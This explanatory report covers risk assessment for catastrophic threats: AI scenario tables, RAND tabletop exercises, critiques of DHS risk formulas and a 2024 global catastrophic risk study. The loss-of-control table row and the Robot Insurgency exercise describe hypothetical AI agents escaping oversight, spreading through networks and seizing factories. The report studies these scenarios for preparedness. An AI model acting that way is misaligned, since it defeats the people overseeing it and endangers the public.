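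| AI-assisted cyberattack | Criminals or a hostile state obtain a model that is good at hacking | Attackers find and use weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them; essential services fail | Misuse detected by the developer, or similar break-ins at several companies |
| Infrastructure failure | A fault arises in an AI system on which many services depend | Small errors compound; the failure passes from one sector to another | Near misses and odd behaviour reported by operators |
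| Loss of control | An AI system acts against its operators' intentions, or people come to depend on AI decisions they cannot reverse | The system escapes or outgrows oversight; attempts to correct or stop it fail | Tests before release; failing that, unexplained activity on computer networks |
| Concentration of power | A company, government or small group gains a decisive lead in AI | The group turns its lead into wealth, surveillance or force; courts, legislatures and rivals can no longer restrain it | Secret or emergency arrangements that avoid normal oversight |

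In most of these cases, somebody outside government has the first chance to notice the threat. An AI developer or a laboratory supplier could see signs of a biological attack during its preparation, while a health agency might know nothing until people fell ill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, held an exercise on such an attack in Munich in February 2025, using a fictional pandemic. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) relied on an epidemiological model from the consultancy Deloitte in their report on the exercise. NTI concluded that existing security systems were not equipped for AI-enabled biological threats, but that somebody could intervene at several points.

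An AI-assisted cyberattack would be hard to recognise as a national crisis because at first it would look like ordinary crime. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that presented senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France with a scenario in which criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale attacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding.

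Infrastructure failures are the hardest to write as a sequence of events. Chin draws on the theory of "normal accidents", in which minor faults in complex and tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended. A scenario that follows one fault from start to finish tends to miss these combinations. Intelligence agencies would also have no plot to uncover, so a government would depend on operators being willing to report small problems.

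Loss of control can be sudden or gradual, and Chin treats the two separately. The gradual form may have no single event to detect. People give AI systems more decisions because the systems make them well, and discover too late that they cannot take back control of them. An exercise needs a crisis that starts on a particular day, so the gradual form is likely to get less rehearsal than it deserves.

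Concentration of power raises the question of who would notice it, since the government itself might be gaining the power. RAND explored part of this problem in its Two Moonshots exercise, in which China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who believed the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage tended to favour bypassing normal government processes. The table lists bypassing those processes as an early warning sign, and players could favour it without having bad motives.

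### RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises

Two Moonshots is part of Infinite Potential, a series that RAND started on its own initiative and funds with gifts and its own income. RAND's Rich Girven wrote that the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

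A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people usually play the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. The players hear about a crisis and discuss what the president should do. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record the questions that the players' decisions depended on, the response capabilities they wanted and the plans they lacked.

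#### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues report that RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times from spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Only 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the same session. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. RAND invited people from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. DHS is not on that list, although it coordinates protection of the infrastructure attacked in the scenario.

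In the first round, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power services. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible.

Their preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system outside human control was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to confront China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess could have been disastrous.

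The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. In every session they also asked about shutting down vulnerable machines, but they did not know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down. Lacking a better guide, they turned to the DHS list of infrastructure sectors, which covers much of the economy and does not show which machines to shut down first.

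The second round was set a week later. The players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

In all four sessions the players wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics and could have wrecked some of the systems the players were trying to save. They agreed that international cooperation was vital, including with China, and wished the two governments had set up a private channel beforehand. In two sessions they disagreed about the public's role. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

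The most serious gaps were in expertise and planning. The players wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, but noted that most people who can do this work for private companies. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a detailed plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the story, which would mean that most of the useful work has to be done before the crisis.

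Players in only one session suggested that the agents might have compromised the telephone and data networks the government would need to coordinate its response. This may be the most important practical point in the report, because nearly everything else the players proposed would have depended on those networks. The number of groups that mention a problem is therefore a poor measure of its importance.

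#### Viral Uplift

RAND used the Viral Uplift scenario more often, with 119 players over ten sessions, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). The players had to deal with both a global pandemic, caused by an AI-designed virus that had escaped by accident, and a race among several states and other groups to acquire similar weapons.

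The players disagreed about how much AI had changed. Some thought it made familiar biological threats worse, while others thought it changed them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. If AI mainly helps groups that are already dangerous, watching those groups may be enough, but if it gives dangerous abilities to people nobody is watching, restricting the models becomes the obvious response. Other disagreements were about when the United States should threaten or retaliate against other countries, and how much scientific and commercial progress it should give up for security.

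The players agreed more easily on what was missing. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring the technology and more intelligence work. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that containing advanced AI abilities appeared infeasible and that players consistently put resilience first, including more vaccines and treatments.

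Surveillance is one of the safer recommendations from these exercises because it would help against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack, whether or not RAND's scenario is realistic. Restrictions on AI models, however, make sense only if AI contributes a good deal to the danger.

### What an exercise can show

Exercises are good for finding out that nobody knows who is in charge, or that a government lacks a power it would need. In the European exercises, officials could not independently evaluate the AI model and depended on its developer's account of the risks. The government in the scenario had also funded and publicly backed the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. A government can fix such problems in advance, whether or not that exact crisis is likely.

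Even this evidence needs checking. When players say that the government cannot shut down a fleet of robots, they may be right, or they may not know about an existing legal power to do so. The second is more plausible in a session with one official and 11 analysts than in one made up entirely of officials. If the people who would hold these jobs in a real crisis do not know about the power, that is also a finding, because they would be unlikely to use it in the first hours.

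Exercises cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. AI agents went out of control in all four Robot Insurgency sessions because RAND had written that into the story. NTI's finding that an AI-assisted attack is "plausible" has a similar weakness, because the scenario was written to be plausible. Adding detail also makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a scenario needs six steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of following the last, the chance of all six happening is less than 2 per cent.

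Open-ended games are only a partial exception. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players explore possible futures for AI. The facilitators repeatedly saw races between AI developers become destabilising. This pattern is evidence of how people behave under rules the designers chose, but because the rules were similar across games, the 43 games are not independent observations of the world.

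Most exercises also begin too late to test whether a government would notice the danger. The OECD found no American exercise about how a new risk emerges, as opposed to how to respond once it has done damage. Robot Insurgency also starts late, after people have died, and within a week a briefing establishes who was responsible. In reality, officials might spend months unsure whether they were dealing with China or a runaway AI system, and might act on the wrong answer.

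RAND has proposed a more informative design that would repeat the scenario but give players a capability they had lacked, such as a way to trace the attack quickly. If those groups made clearly better decisions, DHS would have some evidence about which response capabilities are worth buying. RAND would have to keep everything else the same, whereas in the first four sessions it adjusted the scenario slightly as it went along.

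## Scoring risk by threat, vulnerability and consequence

A scenario shows planners what could happen, but not how much of a limited budget it deserves. To decide that, analysts often give each scenario a number and rank it against the others. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a page from one of the agency's training courses, gives the usual formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attempted attack, usually within a year, and vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Consequence is the average loss if the attack succeeds, measured in units such as deaths or dollars. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss per year, in the same units as the consequence.

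### A worked example

The water plant in the earlier example has a threat of 10 per cent and a vulnerability of 30 per cent. If a successful attack would cost $200 million, the risk is 0.10 × 0.30 × $200 million, or $6 million a year. This is an average, since in any year the plant has a 97 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 3 per cent chance of losing $200 million.

The owner could hire guards, who would halve the vulnerability to 15 per cent, or build a backup supply, which would cut the loss to $50 million. Either option would cost $2 million a year.

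| Choice | Threat × vulnerability × consequence | Risk per year | Risk plus cost of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 × 0.30 × $200m | $6m | $6m |
| Guards | 0.10 × 0.15 × $200m | $3m | $5m |
| Backup supply | 0.10 × 0.30 × $50m | $1.5m | $3.5m |
| Both | 0.10 × 0.15 × $50m | $0.75m | $4.75m |

The backup supply alone is the best choice. Guards would be worth hiring if there were no backup, but with one in place they would save only $750,000 a year. Because the value of one defence depends on the others, an owner cannot simply rank the measures and buy them in order until the money runs out.

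### From floods to terrorism

The formula works well for floods because analysts can measure or model all three terms. They estimate the threat from river records, which typically cover 50 to 100 years and which geologists can extend with traces of older floods. To assess vulnerability, engineers model whether a levee would hold at each water level. Analysts then use data on buildings to estimate the consequence, which is the likely damage. A National Academies committee reviewed six DHS risk methods in 2010 and judged the department's models for natural hazards to be near the state of the art.

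Even these results are rough. During Hurricane Katrina, some of the New Orleans levees collapsed at water levels lower than they were designed to withstand, because the soil underneath was weaker than expected. The committee noted that good assessments of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten, or more.

Terrorism leaves far fewer records, and DHS filled the gaps with assumptions and expert scores. FEMA awarded more than $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008, over half of it through programmes that took some account of risk. It set vulnerability at 1.0 for every applicant because it lacked the staff and time to assess each one. A city that had spent years strengthening its defences would therefore have scored no lower than an otherwise similar city that had done nothing. In most of these programmes, FEMA gave threat a weight of 20 per cent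 and consequence 80 per cent. Population dominated the consequence term, so the money roughly followed population, which may be a fair way to share out grants.

Other methods gave results that were far too precise. In one demonstration with made-up data, analysts scored the protection of an area of downtown Chicago at 52.48 before improvements and 68.78 afterwards, and called this a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee pointed out that if each score could be wrong by 20 per cent, the area might have been better protected before the improvements than after.

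### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

A complicated attack can fail at many points, which a single figure for vulnerability doesn't show. Analysts can separate these points with an *event tree*, a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. They estimate the probability of each branch given that everything earlier on the path has happened, then multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that whole scenario.

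In an invented example, a group has a 5 per cent chance of starting a plot in a given year and a 40 per cent chance of escaping detection while it prepares. If it escapes detection, there is a 25 per cent chance of a major attack that kills 2,000 people and a 75 per cent chance of a botched one that kills 20. The probability of the major attack is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.5 per cent, which adds 10 deaths a year to the expected toll. The botched attack has a probability of 1.5 per cent and adds 0.3 deaths. A plot that the police stop adds none, so the expected toll is 10.3 deaths a year.

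DHS built a much larger tree after a 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006 covered 28 biological agents and divided an attack into 17 stages. Twelve stages represented the attackers' choices, such as the type of target, and five represented chances to detect or stop them.

DHS also asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to review the work. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the 2008 review, explains how the tree produced a ranking:

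1. Analysts took one agent at a time and assumed that the attackers had chosen it.
2. Specialists, most of them from the contractor Battelle, estimated the probability of each branch and how uncertain that probability was.
3. A computer drew a value for every branch from the specialists' ranges and combined the resulting tree with separate estimates of how many people would die. It did this 500 times for each agent.
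4. Analysts weighted each agent's results by the estimated chance that terrorists would choose it.
5. They divided all the results by the total for the 28 agents, so that the average risks added up to 1, and ranked the agents.

Many paths ended early because the attackers failed or the authorities caught them, but each agent still had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and ended in tens of thousands of deaths. The ranking therefore came from adding up many tiny numbers that nobody could check against experience.

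### Mistakes in the ranking

Some of the faults were simple mathematical errors. One stage of the model estimated how many attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the correct average is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 attacks. The department's formula gave 1.25. After the committee pointed this out, DHS's contractor produced a new formula, which gave 91. The model multiplied the number of attacks by the harm from a single attack, so in this example the estimated harm would have been about an eighth of the correct figure with the old formula and about nine times the correct figure with the new one.

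Dividing by the total also removed information that officials needed. If three agents carry risks of 60, 30 and 10 deaths a year, their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If better detection and medical care cut all three tolls by two-thirds, the shares would stay the same. Officials could not tell from the ranking that the country had become much safer, or whether the overall danger justified more spending.

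The tree's more fundamental flaw was that it treated the attackers' decisions as chance events. DHS had borrowed the method from studies of nuclear reactor safety, where equipment failures involve no choice. If scientists discovered that an agent was much deadlier than they had thought, the estimated deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same. The National Research Council argued that analysts should work out the attackers' choices from their aims and their knowledge of American defences, instead of asking specialists to supply probabilities. It advised against basing any decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

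DHS wrote a technical rebuttal (DHS, 2008) but publicly promised that later editions would include "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations". Two years later, the National Academies committee found that the planned changes were only incremental. The model was still so complicated that only its developers could run it, and the committee had "serious doubts" about its usefulness.

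The Department of Health and Human Services, one of the main customers, agreed. It buys drugs and vaccines for use after a biological attack, and it declined to rely on the 2006 or 2008 editions, a similar assessment of chemical terrorism, or a combined one that added radiological and nuclear weapons. Its officials had received a finished document without the software or data, so they could not ask their own questions. They wanted, for example, to group all the attacks that would leave patients needing respiratory care, because the same preparations would help in each case. A DHS representative replied that other customers, including the Department of Defense, were satisfied.

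### Correlation and adaptation

Some of these criticisms apply to the formula itself, even when analysts make no mistakes. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined RAMCAP, a method that DHS used for infrastructure. He objected that such methods ignore correlations between the three terms, define those terms ambiguously, and give no reliable guide to spending.

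An invented example shows the effect of correlation between vulnerability and loss. On half of all days a station is quiet, and an attack would have a 0.1 chance of success and cause a loss of 100 if it succeeded. On the other half it is crowded and the guards cannot check everyone, so the chance is 0.9 and the loss 10,000. The average loss from an attempted attack is half of 0.1 × 100 plus half of 0.9 × 10,000, or 4,505. An analyst who multiplied the average vulnerability (0.5) by the average loss (5,050) would get 2,525, little more than half the true figure.

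The error can also put targets in the wrong order. If a second station always had a vulnerability of 0.5 and a potential loss of 6,000, its score would be 3,000. The analyst would protect it first, although the actual risk at the crowded station is 50 percent higher.

Analysts can fix this by calculating the risk separately for quiet and crowded days, if they know about the correlation. Adaptation, or threat shifting, is harder to deal with.

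Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would cause a loss of 100 at one target and 80 at another. The government then strengthens the first target so that an attack there would cause a loss of only 10. If attackers are assumed to split their attacks evenly, the average loss appears to fall by half, from 90 to 45. But if an attacker always picks the target where the loss would be greatest, the loss actually falls by only 20 per cent, from 100 to 80.

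The same mistake can lead a government to buy the wrong defence. If it instead spent the money on both targets and reduced the loss at each to 50, the even-split calculation would give 50, which looks worse than 45. But an attacker who picks the best target would then cause a loss of 50 instead of 80.

Cox recommended a two-level calculation. Analysts predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence for which that response does the least harm. This method requires analysts to know what the attacker wants and to assume that the attacker chooses well, but real terrorists often stick to familiar methods or misjudge their targets. Even so, protecting both targets in this example is the better policy as long as more than one attack in seven goes to the attacker's best target and the rest are split evenly.

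### The defence of probabilities

Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues, including Steven Bennett, who worked in the DHS risk office, defended the use of probabilities in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They considered expected loss "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" (quoted in Brown and Cox (2011), *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*). They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, for attacks as well as earthquakes.

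According to *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), Ezell added in a later letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack. Ezell also wrote that the critics' small examples did not show that their methods would work on a problem the size of national bioterrorism.

There is also a good practical argument on Ezell's side. Officials have to divide the budget, and spending more on one danger than another usually implies a judgement about likelihood, even if nobody writes it down. Writing it down as a number lets other people challenge it. A structured analysis can also be useful even when its final score is not. The National Academies committee described how a DHS team helped the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey protect one of its facilities against a bomb. A computer simulation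 showed that the damage could be worse than the authority's engineers had expected. The team then compared several combinations of reinforcement and security, and the authority chose one it could afford. The blast simulation seems to have mattered most here, and it did not require an estimate of how likely a bomb was.

Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for what terrorists know if the terrorists know more than the analysts do. In their example, both sides start out believing that attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The government can protect heavily against one attack, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or partly against both, which would cut each death toll to 200,000.

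B is the attacker's better option, so a conventional analysis leads to heavy protection against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40 per cent of cases where it would not. Heavy protection against B would then save an average of 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while partial protection against both would save 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The conventional analysis therefore leads to the worse defence, even though the attacker has never seen that defence.

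Brown and Cox accept that the conventional answer would be right if the attacker could learn only a little more about each plan. The dispute is therefore partly about how much attackers can find out, which will vary from case to case. When the government does not know this, they suggest listing all the probabilities that fit the available evidence and choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. This protects against surprises, but if the evidence rules out very little, a government could end up spending heavily on remote possibilities.

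### Comparing unlike hazards

DHS also has to weigh terrorism against hurricanes, pandemics and accidents, which do different kinds of harm. Suppose hazard A causes an average of 100 deaths and $1 billion of damage a year, while hazard B causes 20 deaths and $5 billion of damage. If officials count each death as a loss of $10 million, A totals $2 billion and B $5.2 billion. If they count each death as $100 million, A totals $11 billion and B $7 billion. The ranking depends on a value judgment, but a single score would make it look like a scientific finding.

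The National Academies committee therefore advised DHS in 2010 not to combine terrorism and natural disasters into one measure of risk. It preferred to show the different harms side by side. It was more hopeful about comparing possible remedies, because a stronger public health system, for example, would help against both a biological attack and an influenza pandemic.

The department's next big comparison was the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011. Its public summary, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), says the assessment supported a presidential directive that told agencies to prepare for the threats posing the greatest risk. It estimated risks over the next five years for several kinds of harm, including deaths, economic losses and psychological distress, and used expert opinion where there was no good record of past events. A draft of the later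 edition, *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), explains that specialists from several intelligence agencies estimated how often cyberattacks on data would occur, but that their agencies had not formally vetted the figures.

The assessment had much less influence than its makers hoped. Andrew Janca, who worked on the 2011 edition and was technical lead for the second in 2015, wrote *SNRA* (2019) as a personal account for congressional staff. DHS dissolved the office responsible for the first edition while its staff were still writing it up, which interrupted the peer review. Using classified data for some events made the whole comparison classified, so most state and local planners could not use it.

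FEMA rewrote the assessment in 2015 using only public sources. Janca says that the White House then decided to edit the findings, that he objected in a way that alienated people whose support he needed, and that the project stalled again. FEMA later withheld the documents, saying they were part of its internal deliberations, but they have been public since August 2021. Janca was not a neutral observer, but his account is more believable because he blames himself for much of what went wrong.

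FEMA used both editions of its *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA)* to set its planning assumptions. According to Janca, they mainly confirmed what the agency already believed about the size and type of catastrophe it should plan for. FEMA publicly concluded in the SNRA that many different hazards pose a significant risk and that the country should prepare for all of them, which does not seem to require detailed scores.

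The 2015 edition was least informative about new dangers. *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a collection of its working papers, describes many threats in words and explains that the team did not assess them quantitatively. *Drivers and Evolving Threats* (2015), an appendix to the draft, likewise discusses growing cyberattacks and ageing infrastructure without scoring them. Leaving out numbers that nobody could defend was honest, but a budget officer comparing scores may treat a missing score as a low one.

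DHS asked RAND for another comparison in 2016. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) sets out a method for identifying the greatest natural and man-made risks and setting priorities across the department's work. RAND designed it partly to answer GAO's criticisms of the department's four-yearly strategy reviews. RAND summarised each hazard on a separate sheet so that officials could look at different kinds of harm separately. It also presented the method as a way to find risks that DHS programmes could reduce. A very large risk that the department can do little about may deserve less of its money than a smaller one it can prevent.

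### What DHS uses now

No single method has replaced the formula. FEMA's training material still includes it, and CISA lists *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, the method that Cox criticised, among its resources for infrastructure owners. HSOAC's use of the three terms to organise its scenarios is easier to defend, because the National Academies committee objected to calculating terrorism risk by simple multiplication.

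DHS has made less progress on the expertise needed to use any of these methods well. The committee's first recommendation was that DHS build a strong risk analysis capability. It thought the central risk office was on the right track, but DHS dissolved that office during the first Strategic National Risk Assessment. Janca, who moved with its work to the department's policy office, says the analytical skills there "hollowed out over time".

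### Technologies with no record of use

The formula is weakest for technologies that nobody has yet used to cause a catastrophe, because analysts lack evidence for all three terms. The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment had this problem even with known diseases. According to the National Research Council, the assessment's model of how an outbreak would spread was more detailed than the data could support for any pathogen on the list.

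Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence compounds the uncertainty in each. If each term could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Unrelated errors often partly cancel out, so the product is usually much closer than that. With a new technology, however, the errors are likely to be related, because all three terms depend on how powerful the technology turns out to be.

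Suppose analysts think a new AI tool is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, the threat is 1 per cent, the vulnerability 10 per cent and the loss 100, so the risk is 0.1. If it helps a lot, the threat is 10 per cent, the vulnerability 50 per cent and the loss 10,000, so the risk is 500. The average risk is about 250, but multiplying the average threat, vulnerability and loss gives about 83, a third of the correct answer. These numbers are invented, but multiplying averages will underestimate the risk from any technology that makes attacks more common, more successful and more harmful at the same time.

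An event tree also contains only the branches its designers thought of. The National Academies committee said that how to include new threats was a large and unsolved question. Experts can score an attack they have never seen, but their scores then depend heavily on assumptions, and adding a long list of speculative attacks makes the results even less certain. For some grants, FEMA responded by halving the weight of threat to 10 per cent. This reduced the damage from a wrong guess about terrorists, but it also reduced the effect that a correct warning about a new kind of attack would have on where the money went.

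*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the method but using less precise estimates. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a modern AI model has no separate parts of that kind, and it may fail in new ways. Assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, which may each cover a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions.

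Broad bands are clearly better than "31.06 percent", and written assumptions give critics something to check. But the evidence is still missing, so two careful teams could place the same catastrophe several bands apart, and neither could prove the other wrong. The method also adds the estimates into a report card, where a guess about loss of control could outweigh many better-supported estimates of smaller harms. Willis and colleagues chose not to rely on probabilities for global catastrophes.

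DHS could still prepare for new technologies without scoring each one. The National Research Council recommended a quick first assessment of newly recognised biological threats to decide which need a full study. The 2010 committee wanted DHS to decide in advance which developments would justify adding a new scenario to its models, such as a change in a terrorist group's abilities or a technology that creates a new weakness. Analysts could apply this test without knowing the yearly probability of an attack, since they would only have to show that something important had changed.

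## The 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment

HSOAC compared global catastrophic risks for DHS and FEMA without using the usual formula. Willis and colleagues describe how six kinds of catastrophe could happen, how much harm they would do and how good the evidence is. They give probabilities only where they think the science supports them. RAND announced the study (research report RR-A2981-1) in its newsletter of 31 October 2024, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*.

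The assessment covers six risks: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, rapid and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics (including those caused by synthetic biology) and supervolcanoes.

A separate team reviewed the published research on each risk. The main search covered work from January 2013 to September 2023. The study summarizes existing findings and includes no new models or expert surveys.

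### The same questions for every risk

All six teams worked through the same questions. They asked which natural and human processes could lead to a catastrophe, what harm would follow and how soon, and whether the risk would change over the next ten years. They also asked what people had done or could do about it, and how strong the evidence was. To describe the harm, they used four categories:

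- *Mortality* is the number of deaths within a few years, in four bands: millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more.
- *Ecosystem instability* runs from minor damage, through significant damage and a shift to a different kind of ecosystem, to complete destruction.
- *Societal instability* covers economic losses and failures of government, with no fixed steps on the scale.
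- *Reduced human capability* is the loss of things people need for a decent life, such as health, social ties and control over their surroundings. It runs from slight to complete.

For the last three, the teams also considered how far the harm would reach (from one region to the whole globe) and how long it would last (from months to centuries).

Willis and colleagues wanted to measure more than deaths because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring government and the economy to a halt. They also wanted a method that people with different ethical views could accept. Utilitarians may put preventing extinction first, since on some assumptions 80 trillion more people could be born. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this would amount to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", and other critics think governments owe more to vulnerable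 people alive today. The study records several kinds of harm and leaves readers to decide how much each matters.

The scales are rough. By official counts, COVID-19 killed about seven million people, which puts it in the lowest mortality band. Two analysts could easily disagree about how badly a government had failed, because the study sets no thresholds for that.

The teams rated their confidence as high, medium or low. Unsurprisingly, they had high confidence that humanity can recover from an event that is not catastrophic, and that it cannot recover from extinction. They had medium confidence that people understand how societies recover from a catastrophe, because history offers some examples. They had low confidence in what is known about how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilization or to extinction, and about whether a collapsed civilization would recover. These are the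 steps that turn a global catastrophe into an existential one, so the study provides much less information about existential risk than its subject might suggest.

### How a storyline works

Willis and colleagues set out each risk as a storyline, from cause to consequence. Their material on AI and nuclear war supplies a good example:

1. An AI system that helps commanders interpret warnings reports a nuclear attack that is not happening.
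2. A national leader, who may have only tens of minutes to decide, believes the report and orders retaliation.
3. The other side fires back, and the explosions kill hundreds of millions of people.
4. Particles high in the atmosphere cool the planet for years, and many more people die indirectly.

Nobody can put a defensible probability on the whole sequence, but some steps are much better understood than others. Physicists know a great deal about what nuclear explosions do. The effects on climate are harder to predict, and it is harder still to predict whether a frightened leader would trust the machine. Laying out the steps therefore shows where more research might help.

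The scenario also shows where a government could intervene. It could keep AI out of the warning system or require people to check the AI's reports. It could also negotiate arms reductions, build shelters and store food. Planners can test these measures against variations of the scenario. For example, if a faulty radar caused the false alarm instead of AI, shelters would still be useful but rules about AI would not.

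Officials can't tell from a storyline how much to spend on one catastrophe rather than another. An AI false alarm and an asteroid strike may deserve very different budgets even if they are described equally vividly. The study's main findings, in the table below, give officials only some of the information they would need to set those budgets.

| Risk | Likelihood | Evidence | Trend over the next decade |
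|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, but very uncertain |
| Asteroids and comets | About once in 10 million years for a 3,000-metre object | Craters and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Climate change | Less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
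| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
| Pandemics | Growing because of human behaviour | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, limited on when, where and with what global effects | Constant |

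### Supervolcanoes, where the frequency is usable

A supereruption throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, about a quarter of the volume of the Grand Canyon. The most recent known one was at Taupō in New Zealand, about 26,500 years ago. Because there are no modern examples, geologists estimate how often they occur from deposits in rock and sulphur trapped in polar ice.

Some older estimates put the average gap between supereruptions as high as 714,000 years. Later researchers allowed for eroded or undiscovered deposits and lowered the figure to 17,000 years. A study of ice cores then arrived at 14,300 years, partly because it detected two huge eruptions that have no known deposits. Willis and colleagues settled on roughly 15,000 years, which means a chance of about 0.2 per cent over the 30 years that the Act specifies.

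The 17,000-year estimate is still rough, with a 95 per cent range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. But two independent kinds of evidence agree fairly well, and new data could improve the estimate. That is about as much as we can expect for an event that has never happened in recorded history.

The estimates of harm are much weaker. Hot gas and rock would kill nearly everyone within about 100 kilometres, and the study puts short-term deaths at between tens of thousands and tens of millions, with moderate confidence. Most of the danger would come later, when sulphur in the upper atmosphere cooled the planet and ruined harvests. The study puts the toll from that stage at hundreds of millions to billions, with low confidence. Willis and colleagues admit that most of the available figures are speculative, and give the example of a news website quoting a scientist.

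Multiplying the yearly chance by 100 million deaths gives an average of about 6,700 deaths a year, and multiplying it by a billion gives 67,000. Both results are less scientific than they look, because the yearly chance comes from ice cores but the death tolls are close to guesswork.

### Two words the study uses in an unusual way

Specialists commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much anyone learns. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and research can reduce it. For supereruptions, not knowing whether the average time between eruptions is 5,200 or 48,000 years is epistemic uncertainty. Even if geologists knew the true average, they could not say which century would bring the next eruption, and that remaining uncertainty is aleatory.

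Willis and colleagues use "aleatory" and "epistemic" in almost the reverse of their usual senses. They call uncertainty aleatory when the missing facts are "known or knowable", and epistemic when the facts are unknown and cannot be known, such as the true probability of nuclear war. They add that research can sometimes turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty.

The assessment's terminology is partly close to ordinary usage, because it also associates aleatory uncertainty with variation that analysts can describe statistically. But its definition of "epistemic" could mislead an official deciding what research to fund. The word usually describes questions that research might answer, whereas an official who took the assessment's definition literally would think it meant that research was probably hopeless.

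### The case against probabilities, and the law

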